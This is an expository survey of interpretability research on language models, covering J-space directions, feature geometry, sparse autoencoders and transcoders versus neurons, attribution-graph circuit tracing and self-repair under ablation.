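*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reports a case where a model uses the same direction for some tasks and not for others. The paper studies directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. To find them, the researchers first calculate how a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ affects the residual stream at the last layer, at the same position and all later ones. Averaging this over a thousand prompts removes effects specific to one context and gives a matrix J. The model uses another matrix, U, to turn its last layer into scores for each token, and each row of UJ is a direction at layer ℓ for one token.

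The researchers call these directions J-lens vectors, and use "J-space" for the activations that can be formed by combining a small number of them, usually 25 at most. One experiment used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the direction for "spider" was active, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component with an "ant" component, the model answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 such prompts, these replacements produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

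These vectors could have worked only because the researchers had selected them for their effect on words. To check this, the team used a difference of means to find a direction for each unspoken concept, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part usually accounted for only 10–15% of the direction's variance. Swapping that part alone changed the answer as predicted on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers held the J-space part fixed. Across all activations, the J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. The share of variance that Dey and colleagues measured is therefore a poor guide to what matters for a particular behaviour.

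Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, offers a reason for the outsized effect. Far more of the network's components read from or write to J-space directions than ordinary directions, about a hundred times as many in some places.

The clearest evidence about how the model uses a direction comes from eight short passages whose language it had to recognise. For a Spanish passage, the direction for "Spanish" was active whether the model was naming the language, answering questions that depended on it, continuing the passage or checking whether the passage switched languages. The researchers then swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one. The model now said the language was French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish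 and still noticed an inserted French sentence. Writing Spanish requires some information about the language, so the model must also carry that information in a form that the swap did not change. If intervening on one direction has no effect, that is therefore weak evidence that a network ignores the property.

The method misses concepts that take more than one token to write, and its results are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the network. Exchanges often failed when the original concept was only weakly active. In a test of countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 exchanges gave the predicted answer, and exchanges of number words did especially badly. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space or represent them along directions the method doesn't find.

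### Circles

Some features do not fit on a single direction. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 small and Mistral-7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. In an idealised version, the model stores day k, counting from Monday as 0, at the point

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)).

The first coordinate is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so a probe along that axis cannot distinguish them. No single steering vector can move every day forward by two, because the step from Monday to Wednesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Saturday. The model would instead have to rotate each day's point by two-sevenths of a circle.

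Lee and colleagues count circles among the counterexamples to the strong version of the hypothesis, along with the spirals that some models use to represent numbers when adding. Whether a circle is a counterexample depends on what "linear" means. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that a linear feature can have more than one dimension, and the circle lies in a plane. The days of the week also pass the test that Lee and colleagues propose, because a linear probe can classify every day correctly using seven directions, one pointing at each day. The circle therefore counts against the claim that each feature has one direction, but not against the claim that linear probes can read it.

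Researchers also dispute whether the circle is a feature at all. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports experiments in which circles of months emerged when a network compressed and reconstructed features that each had a single direction. A circular arrangement could therefore be a by-product of storing twelve related features in a small space. The same experiments suggest that some features do encode coordinates, such as the value of a cosine, so this explanation may not cover every case. A plot of the activations cannot show whether the circle is a feature, but an intervention can help. If moving a point around the circle makes the model give the correspondingly later day, the model is using the circle's geometry.

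### Roles and fillers

Sums of directions have trouble with order. If the representation of "cats chase dogs" were simply the vector for "cats" plus those for "chase" and "dogs", it would be identical to that of "dogs chase cats". The same problem arises for 4 − 7 and 7 − 4. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that networks solve it by multiplication. In their account, which builds on work by Smolensky from 1990, every element of a structure (a filler) combines with its position (a role). The representation is

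W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

where f and r are the vectors for fillers and roles, and ⊗ is the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. W and b convert the resulting grid of numbers into an activation vector.

For example, let "cats" be (1, 0), "dogs" (0, 1), the subject role (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, "cats chase dogs" gives this grid:

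| | Subject | Object |
|---|---|---|
| cats | 1 | 0 |
| dogs | 0 | 1 |

"Dogs chase cats" has its 1s in the other two cells, so the two sentences now have different representations. The network finds the subject by reading the first column, which for "Cats chase dogs" is (1, 0), or "cats".

McCoy and colleagues tested this by fitting the formula to a network's activations and then replacing those activations with the formula's output. The networks' behaviour remained largely unchanged. They found such structure in seven language models and studied one, GPT-OSS-20b, in detail on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. When they edited the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" from the subject to the object, the network behaved as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The network therefore uses the structure that researchers can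 decode, at least on tasks like these, where the roles are fairly easy to specify in advance.

To represent 10,000 words in 10 roles, the formula needs 10,010 vectors and a rule for combining them. A defender of plain sums could instead treat "cats as subject" and "cats as object" as two separate features, each with its own direction, since the grid is still a sum with one term for each pair. But a network would then have to learn 100,000 unrelated directions. The formula can also handle new combinations. McCoy and colleagues fitted it to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and it still worked on sentences in which "scientist" was the subject, a pair that a list of unrelated directions would not have included.

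## Learned features compared with neurons

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find directions without anyone naming a property first, as a difference of means requires. It can also find far more directions than the layer has neurons, which principal component analysis can't. For several years, many researchers therefore expected the features SAEs learn to replace neurons as the basic parts of an explanation, but recent comparisons have made this much less certain.

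### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a network with one hidden layer, which researchers train on the activations of another network while leaving that network's weights alone. Given an activation vector h, it computes

z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

The first line is the encoder, which gives each learned feature an activation. The second is the decoder, which rebuilds h from those activations. Each column of W_d is a direction in representation space, and z contains the amount of each direction to add. Training adjusts both sets of weights to make the following as small as possible, on average over a large body of text:

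|h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty, increases with the features' activations, weighted by λ, and so favours rebuilding each vector from only a few learned features. Penalising the number of active features would be more direct, but Barez and colleagues explain that a small change in the weights usually leaves that number the same, so it gives no guidance for training. They also explain that researchers usually fix the length of every column of W_d at 1 because otherwise the SAE could halve all its activations and double the length of every column, which would lower the penalty without making the activations any sparser.

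The three features at 120 degrees show how the penalty could uncover a network's features. When only b is present, the two neurons hold −0.5 and 0.87. One possible SAE has columns along the neuron axes, in both the positive and negative directions because z cannot be negative. It needs two active elements to rebuild the vector, and its penalty is 1.37λ. An SAE with columns along the three feature directions needs only one active element, and its penalty is λ. Both rebuild the vector exactly, so the second has the lower loss.

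The penalty also causes shrinkage. If a feature has a true value of 1, training minimises (1 − z)² + λz, which gives z = 1 − λ/2, so the activation is always slightly too low. Newer designs avoid this: a TopK SAE keeps only the k largest activations on each input, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each learned feature and leaves activations above it unchanged.

A transcoder has the same form but a different target. It reads the vector h′ that enters an MLP and tries to predict what the MLP will output:

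z = ReLU(W_e h′ + b_e)

MLP(h′) ≈ W_d z + b_d

An SAE describes what a layer's activations contain, while a transcoder imitates the step that computes them. A transcoder has the same equations as an ordinary MLP, but it usually has many more hidden units, and only a few are active at once. For example, each MLP in Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons, and one transcoder for such an MLP has about 262,000 learned features, of which about 47 are active on an average token. The equations allow a learned feature to copy a neuron.

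### Why researchers expected better parts

Part of the case for learned features came from older work on sparse dictionary learning, which represents each data point as a sum of a few learned components. In 1996 Olshausen and Field applied this approach to natural images and found components that resembled the responses of cells in the visual cortex. Other studies suggested that when each data point is a sum of a few directions, the method can often recover those directions. If language models store features in superposition, their activations should be data of this kind.

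Early experiments were encouraging too. Conmy and Nanda, at Google DeepMind, trained an SAE with 131,072 learned features on GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Other researchers had already made the model's writing angrier by adding a vector to its activations, the difference between its activations on "Anger" and "Calm". The learned feature most active on the word "Anger" clearly concerned anger. Steering with that feature alone produced more angry vocabulary than the original vector did, with the same damage to the model's general predictions.

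A second trial, with a vector for weddings, was less successful. When Conmy and Nanda kept only the learned features they could interpret, the resulting vector steered the model less well than the original. Several learned features also had nearly the same meaning, including two for "wedding" and two for a blank space.

### Splitting, absorption and repeated training

Researchers choose the number of learned features before training an SAE, and this choice affects which features they find. In a larger SAE, one learned feature often splits into several. Barez and colleagues give the example of a "bank" feature that splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks. Splitting can be helpful because it gives more detail, but it means that the number of features in an SAE does not depend on the network alone.

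Absorption is more serious because it makes a learned feature unreliable. Suppose one learned feature stands for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". Both should activate on "short". If each has an activation of 1 and their directions are perpendicular, the penalty is 2λ. The SAE can lower this penalty, the same one that favoured the true features in the triangle, by turning the "short" direction halfway towards the "starts with S" direction. The "short" feature alone, with an activation of 1.41, then rebuilds the same vector for a penalty of 1.41λ. As a result, the "starts with S" feature no longer activates on "short", although it still activates on other words that start with S.

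An inactive learned feature is therefore weak evidence that its concept is missing from the activations. Researchers can detect absorption by training a probe for the concept and looking for inputs where the probe responds strongly but the learned feature does not. But they must already know which concept to look for, which removes one of the main reasons for using an SAE.

Retraining an SAE on the same data from a different random start also changes the features it learns. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half stay the same, though common features with a clear meaning are more stable. Classical dictionary learning guarantees a unique answer only if the directions are close enough to perpendicular, and the directions in a language model probably overlap too much. Leask and colleagues concluded in 2025 that SAEs do not find canonical units, meaning a single right set of parts.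 Barez and colleagues therefore advise researchers to present learned features as one valid approximation and to use interventions to check whether the model depends on them.

### Learned features in untrained networks

Much of the evidence that learned features are easier to interpret than neurons comes from automatic scoring. One language model describes what activates a feature, and a language model then uses the description to predict which words in new texts will activate it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether such scores reflect anything a network has learned.

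Researchers trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. In one kind of copy, they replaced each weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so that no word had a consistent representation. They scored 100 learned features from each SAE. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance.

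A network with random weights has learned nothing about language, so the meaning of its learned features must have another source, which may be the text itself. Text is sparse because most words are rare, and a random network may preserve that sparsity. A learned feature that responds only to the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe accurately, whether or not the network has learned anything about days.

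Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each learned feature's activation was spread over different tokens, and found a difference between trained and random networks that the scores did not reflect. The spread grew in later layers of the trained networks, as it should if the features become more abstract, while features in the random networks remained tied to one or a few tokens. The scores separated trained from random networks better in the smallest models. Bricken and colleagues had found in 2023 that the scores separated the two well in one-layer networks.

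Heap and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE may be describing a random network correctly, since even a random network does something simple with its input. So their result is mainly evidence against the scores. It weakens any argument for preferring learned features to neurons because they are easier for language models to describe.

### Detecting harmful intent

Another way to judge learned features is to test whether they help with a task that matters for its own sake. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, chose detecting users who ask for something harmful. They reasoned that a probe limited to a few learned features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data, and so should do better on unfamiliar prompts than an ordinary probe that can use the whole activation vector.

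They trained both kinds of probe on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. The test prompts included new jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a model's refusals, and harmful-looking text with a harmless instruction, such as to rewrite it in capital letters. They measured the AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

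The ordinary probe scored about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single learned feature scored lower, even after the team trained the SAE further on conversations. Probes with five or more learned features came close, but a small gap usually remained. The learned-feature probes were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but lost accuracy on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Part of the problem was that the SAE lost information. When the team trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the real activations, its AUROC on unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.04 to 0.05.

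The learned features also exposed a flaw in the training data. One of the features that best separated the two training sets responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected this before the comparison, so the ordinary probe also benefited. They think they could have found the flaw without the learned features, because Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar ones by looking at the texts that most activate an ordinary probe.

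Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that such tests do not measure what SAEs are for. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not give sparse probes that generalise better. For instance, if harmful intent combines dozens of real features, a probe restricted to five of them would do worse however good the SAE was. He thought the experiment tested the general hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, and that this may be false.

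The objection is sound but limited, and Smith and colleagues had already written that they were no longer sure even an ideal SAE should perform better. One of them replied that the size of the gap still suggests a failure to find the right concept, either because harmful intent is not a single concept in the model or because the SAE missed it. He added that the team had also lost confidence because of other failed applications, such as removing knowledge from a model, and known flaws such as absorption.

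Marks proposed a test that he considers fairer, in which people read the learned features and decide which ones a classifier may use. He and his colleagues had done this with a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed the learned features related to gender, without needing data that separated gender from profession. But Marks concedes that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, so the task was easier than he had thought.

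By the end of the exchange, the two sides largely agreed about what SAEs find. One member of the team compared SAEs to clustering, which sorts data into useful groups that need not be the true ones. Marks agreed and said he had always used SAEs that way. On this view, learned features can suggest explanations, but a feature is not part of the network just because an SAE found it.

### Subject and verb in Llama 3.1

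Many earlier comparisons with learned features may have made neurons look worse than they are by measuring them in the wrong place. They treated the entries of an MLP's output, after multiplication by W₂, as the "neurons", although these entries lack a privileged basis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses the activations before W₂ instead.

The task was to make a verb agree with its subject. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "have" to "has". The study used four kinds of sentence and measured behaviour by the margin between the two verbs. It ranked components by their estimated effect on this margin in 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. It then kept the highest-ranked components as a circuit and tested the circuit on 40 other pairs. Circuits made of activations from before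 W₂ needed about a hundredth as many components as circuits made of the outputs, but somewhat more than circuits made of SAE features.

A better estimate of each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's activation in small steps from its value on one sentence to its value on the other, and averages how sensitive the output is to the neuron along the way. The result is noisy in deep networks. The alternative, RelP, calculates the effect once, treating the nonlinear parts of the network as linear near the given input. The study used this approximation only to choose the neurons, and tested the resulting circuits on the real model.

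With RelP, about 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's nearly 459,000 MLP neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, so the circuit was as sparse as one made of learned features. The SAE circuits could also include the SAE's reconstruction error as an extra component. Circuits of neurons don't need an error term, because neurons are the model's own parts.

Neurons also did well when the method used only one sentence from each pair, which is useful because researchers can't always construct a matching sentence that differs only in the relevant respect. But subject-verb agreement is a narrow task, and people may not understand a circuit even if it is sparse. Two hundred neurons can account for the choice between "have" and "has" without anyone knowing what most of them do, and according to the study, its more comprehensive circuits contain too many neurons to interpret easily.

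### Learned features that copy neurons

If neurons and learned features both give small circuits, some of the same parts may appear in both kinds of circuit. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked for this overlap in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

These models use gated MLPs, in which a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers that depend on the input, σ(g) × u. It can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative, usually in response to different inputs, so Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each neuron as two units. Each unit reads from one direction in the residual stream and writes to another, just as a learned feature does. They call a learned feature a neuron feature if both of its directions closely match those of the same neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or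 0.7. (Identical directions have a similarity of 1 and perpendicular ones 0.)

The table gives examples from about two-thirds of the way through each model. The last column is the share of all occasions on which any learned feature was active.

| Model | Neuron features, share of learned features | Neuron features, share of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 8.0% | 56.1% |
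| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

Neuron features accounted for more than half of activations in most of the transcoders. This is much higher than their share of the learned features because they are active, on average, over ten times as often as other features. Early layers have few neuron features, though. In Gemma 3 4B, they make up almost none of the learned features at first and become common only about halfway through the network.

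Neuron features also seem to account for most of what transcoders get right about the computation. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the outputs of an MLP in Gemma 3 4B and a transcoder respond to small changes in input. The similarity was about 0.3 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Neuron features alone also scored about 0.3, while the other learned features alone scored 0.05. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the contributions of the neuron features connected with addition cut the model's accuracy at adding from 94.3% to 30.6%.

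The evidence on repeated training is less clear than the paper's abstract suggests. In a TopK transcoder with 32,000 learned features, 9,800 reappeared when the researchers trained it again from another random start, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. In a JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 learned features, about 67,000 reappeared, but there were only 13,000 neuron features in total. Most of the stable features in that transcoder were therefore not neuron features, and Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain what they were. They may be real features that single neurons do not capture.

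Another experiment shows that reconstruction does little to determine which features a transcoder learns. When the researchers initialised a transcoder's encoder randomly, 11% of its learned features read from roughly the same direction as a neuron after training. When they initialised the encoder with the neurons' own directions, 92% did. Both transcoders reached the same training loss, so how well they imitate the layer gives no reason to prefer either.

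### Predicting outputs and rebuilding activations

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested neurons as a direct replacement for transcoders. They kept only a layer's most active neurons, typically 32 to 128 of them, set the rest to zero, and passed the result through a trained linear correction. They measured how much the replacement changed the model's predicted probabilities and how much of the variance in the layer's output it failed to reproduce.

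The neurons preserved the predictions better than the transcoders did but reproduced the activations less well. The researchers infer that transcoders use some of their capacity on structure that makes little difference to the model's behaviour. This fits the finding that the J-space in Claude contained little of the variance but had a large effect on answers. The comparison was not quite even, because the linear correction applied to the neurons learned partly from the model's own predictions, while transcoders are usually trained only for reconstruction and sparsity. Without the correction, the neurons did badly on both measures in Gemma 3 4B.

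Neurons also did better in a set of 113 classification tasks on topics such as sentiment, code and toxicity. The researchers gave a simple classifier either the most useful single neuron or the most useful single learned feature. In Llama 3.1 8B, the neuron worked better on 79 tasks, the feature from a transcoder with 32,000 learned features worked better on 15, and the other 19 were ties. But a neuron can be useful for predicting a property without representing that property.

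### Word pairs and weaker activations

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoder features on 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security" and "prime factors". They trained classifiers to detect each pair, and those using neurons had a high mean AUROC of 0.988. But in Gemma 3 4B, the text that most activated the chosen neuron never contained the pair, while the text that most activated the chosen transcoder feature contained it for 75.6% of the pairs.

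Transcoders clearly have an advantage over neurons for concepts this specific, but its size depends on the transcoder. For Qwen 3 4B, the best transcoder matched 21.7% of the pairs, a plain TopK transcoder matched 2.6%, and neurons matched 0.6%. The researchers are also unsure whether the model itself uses a separate feature for each pair or whether having one is merely convenient for the transcoder. The word-pair test cannot settle this because it involves no intervention on the model.

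Neurons also remain polysemantic when only moderately active. To test this, the researchers showed a language model ten passages that activated one unit and ten that activated another, then asked it which group a new passage belonged to. When all the passages came from the strongest activations, neurons did about as well as learned features. When the passages came from across the whole activation range, scores fell noticeably more for neurons than for features.

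Learned features sometimes separate meanings that a neuron mixes. When Gemma 3 4B was asked to translate the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in one layer were active, and none stood for red alone. Transcoder features at the same place combined two to four neurons each, and some responded specifically to red. This is a single example, but it fits the theory of superposition and shows a use for learned features that they would not have if they only copied neurons.

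### What remains of the case against neurons

It is still largely true that neurons are polysemantic, but it no longer follows that researchers should replace them with learned features. A polysemantic neuron can have a clear meaning when it is strongly active, and a set of neurons can form a compact circuit even if each has other roles. Learned features have their own faults, and many of the most active ones turn out to be neurons. A study that uses an SAE or a transcoder now needs to show that the SAE or transcoder does better than the neurons it replaces, measured before the output projection.

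This applies most clearly to late layers, strong activations and behaviours like verb agreement or addition. In early layers, and for rare or very specific concepts, the case for learned features is still stronger. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied models without chat training, used mostly English text and did not ask people to judge how interpretable the units were. Their main results also concern models in which every neuron is available on every token. Many newer models divide their MLPs into many "experts" and use only a few at a time, which gives them far more neurons that can specialise. In one such model, Gemma 4 26B, neurons matched 20.1% of the word pairs, so the advantage of learned features may be smaller in such models.

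## Whether explanations of parts add up to an explanation of behaviour

A list of a network's neurons or learned features doesn't explain how they work together. One neuron may respond to Texas and another to capital cities, yet the model may not combine the two when it says "Austin". Researchers who want to explain behaviour from a network's parts therefore look for circuits, which include both the parts and the connections between them. Barez and colleagues trace this idea to a 2020 research programme in which Olah and colleagues described networks as interpretable features connected by understandable algorithms.

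Finding a circuit usually takes four steps:

1. Choose the kind of part (attention heads, neurons or learned features) and a number that measures the behaviour, such as the margin by which the model prefers "have" to "has".
2. Score each part's influence on that number. Ablating every part in turn takes too long in a large model, so researchers often multiply a part's activation by its gradient, the rate at which the number changes as the activation changes. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.3 scores 0.6.
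3. Prune the network by keeping only the parts and connections with the highest scores.
4. Ablate everything else and measure the circuit's faithfulness.

Connections are harder to prune than parts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that about 200 neurons could account for verb agreement, but when the connections between neurons were pruned as well, getting above 80% faithfulness required keeping about 100,000 connections.

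### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model correctly completed it with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence, and either would produce the same answer.

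To find out, they built an attribution graph, a diagram of how one prompt leads to one output token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method. It starts with a cross-layer transcoder, whose learned features each read from the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the feature activations at each layer, the transcoder estimates the MLP output at layer ℓ as

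ŷ_ℓ = W₁→ℓ a₁ + W₂→ℓ a₂ + … + W_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. The researchers replaced the model's MLPs with it and added an error node at every layer and token to correct for the difference between its output and the MLPs' output. They also froze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, at their values from the original run. The resulting model gives exactly the same output as the real one. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for that prompt, because the error terms are specific to it.

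Freezing makes it easy to calculate one feature's direct influence on another, which is the first feature's activation multiplied by the total weight of the direct paths between them. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph and then manually group features with related meanings.

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". The graph also showed a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

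The graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on Claude itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it completed the sentence with something else. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the answer depends on an intermediate representation of the state, which nobody could have established from the answer "Austin" alone.

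### The same steps in another model's neurons

Arora and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the study on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using ordinary MLP neurons. For the Dallas question, they kept the 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens. From these they chose 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

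They then scaled each group's activations up or down. Scaling five of the six groups could change the model's top answer in ways that fitted their labels. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. The "state" group had no such effect. Changing the activation of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group could also switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 questions of this type.

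Both studies support the claim that a language model can answer such questions by first identifying the state. They used different models and different kinds of part, so the claim does not depend on one choice of either. Their agreement does not show that learned features and neurons are the same parts, or that either is the right kind of part to use. The match between the groups is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Arora and colleagues already knew which groups Lindsey and colleagues had found, and chose 23 of 257 neurons by hand. The interventions are more convincing, because their effects on the model's answers could have been inconsistent with the labels. Both methods treat attention patterns as fixed, so both could miss the same part of the mechanism.

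### What the graphs leave unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They acknowledge that this share is hard to quantify and that their published examples are successes. They say that even in these examples they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One reason is that the transcoder is a rough substitute for the MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues ran their best transcoder for a smaller, 18-layer model without error nodes or frozen attention. Its most likely next token matched the real model's on only half of the test prompts. (They had left out prompts that the real model got wrong or found very easy.)

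Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Completeness is the average share of a node's input that comes from nodes other than error nodes, with more influential nodes weighted more heavily. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error node. Suppose "Austin" gets 80% of its input from "Texas" and the rest from an error node, and "Texas" gets 80% of its input from "Dallas" and the rest from another error node. Completeness is then 0.80, but the replacement score is 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. One more such step would lower the replacement score to 0.51.

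This explains why long chains are hard to trace even when each link seems accurate. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With ordinary transcoders, which write to a single layer and so need more steps, completeness was 0.78 but the replacement score was only 0.37. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents software for building such graphs, reports a completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. The best of four designs in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reached a completeness of 0.902 and a replacement score of 0.617. The studies used different models and prompts, so these figures do not show a trend.

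Both scores describe the full graph, but people can understand only a much smaller one. When Ameisen and colleagues pruned one graph from 236 nodes to 55, its completeness fell from 0.87 to 0.70. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar problem with circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features. The circuits that researchers had interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21, and removing the error nodes from the residual stream made the model break down.

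Sometimes the unexplained part is the important one. Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude's refusal of a request, written in scrambled spelling, for malware. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't find out how the model had recognised the request as harmful.

The substitute may also produce the right activations through different computations from the real model's. To check, Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change inside both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. A graph is therefore better evidence for a single link than for a long chain. Researchers need to test the whole chain on the real model, as they did with Texas and California.

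### Multiple-choice questions

Freezing the attention patterns also means that the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude when the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. According to the graph, the model answered "B" because a feature for text after "(B)" was active. The graph leaves out how the model identified 1945 as correct. Using other methods, the researchers found three features that activate on correct options and showed that these affect the answer, but they could only guess how attention uses them.

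In 2023 Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind had already met a related difficulty in a much larger model, Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. To test whether circuit analysis would work at that size, they studied how the model picks the letter for its answer to a multiple-choice question after identifying the correct answer. Standard methods identified a small set of attention heads and MLPs behind the final choice. Some heads attended to the correct letter and promoted it, apparently by representing something like "the second item in a list". The researchers could reduce what these heads read to a few dimensions without harming performance on ordinary questions. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, this account explained only part of what the heads did.

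The change matters little to a person who understands multiple-choice questions, so an explanation of how the model chooses an option should still hold after it. The heads must also have been using something else, and this did not show up on the ordinary questions.

Tracing large models has become much easier since 2023. Lindsey and colleagues applied their method to a commercial model, and Anthropic (2025) released tools that produce attribution graphs for models with public weights. *CLT-Forge* trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on one machine with eight GPUs. But Claude's answer of "B" shows that researchers still lack a full account of how a model chooses between options.

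### One token at a time

An attribution graph explains one output token, but researchers can learn something about a longer stretch of text from that token. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a line that ended naturally in "habit". They found such planned words in about half the poems they examined.

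Most behaviour that matters for safety spans much more text than a couplet. A model that works through a problem may write thousands of tokens, each of which becomes input for the next. Anthropic reports that people need a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of tens of words. At one graph per token, a 5,000-token answer would need 5,000 graphs and an explanation of how they fit together.

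*Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)* (2026) explains why it is also difficult to intervene on long answers. If researchers edit one step of a model's written reasoning and keep the later text, the model continues from text it would probably not have written. If they let it rewrite the rest, the new version often differs so much that it is hard to compare with the original. Some researchers therefore treat whole sentences as the parts, and measure how the final answer changes when the model rewrites one of them. The resulting explanation is at the level of the model's behaviour and gives less detail about its internals.

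### When other components compensate

Ablation results are hard to interpret when later components compensate for the ablated one, an effect researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for single attention heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the score of the correct next token, apart from any use that later components make of it. They define

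self-repair = change in score − change in direct effect

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the score, and ablating it lowers the score by 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in the later layers of several families of models. It was usually incomplete, and for the same head it varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

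Some self-repair happens without any other component reacting to the ablation. Before computing its scores, a model divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. Suppose the correct token's score is 15, of which the head supplies 0.5, and the rest grows by 2%. The new score is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a fall of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this rescaling and think a single explanation for all of it is unlikely.

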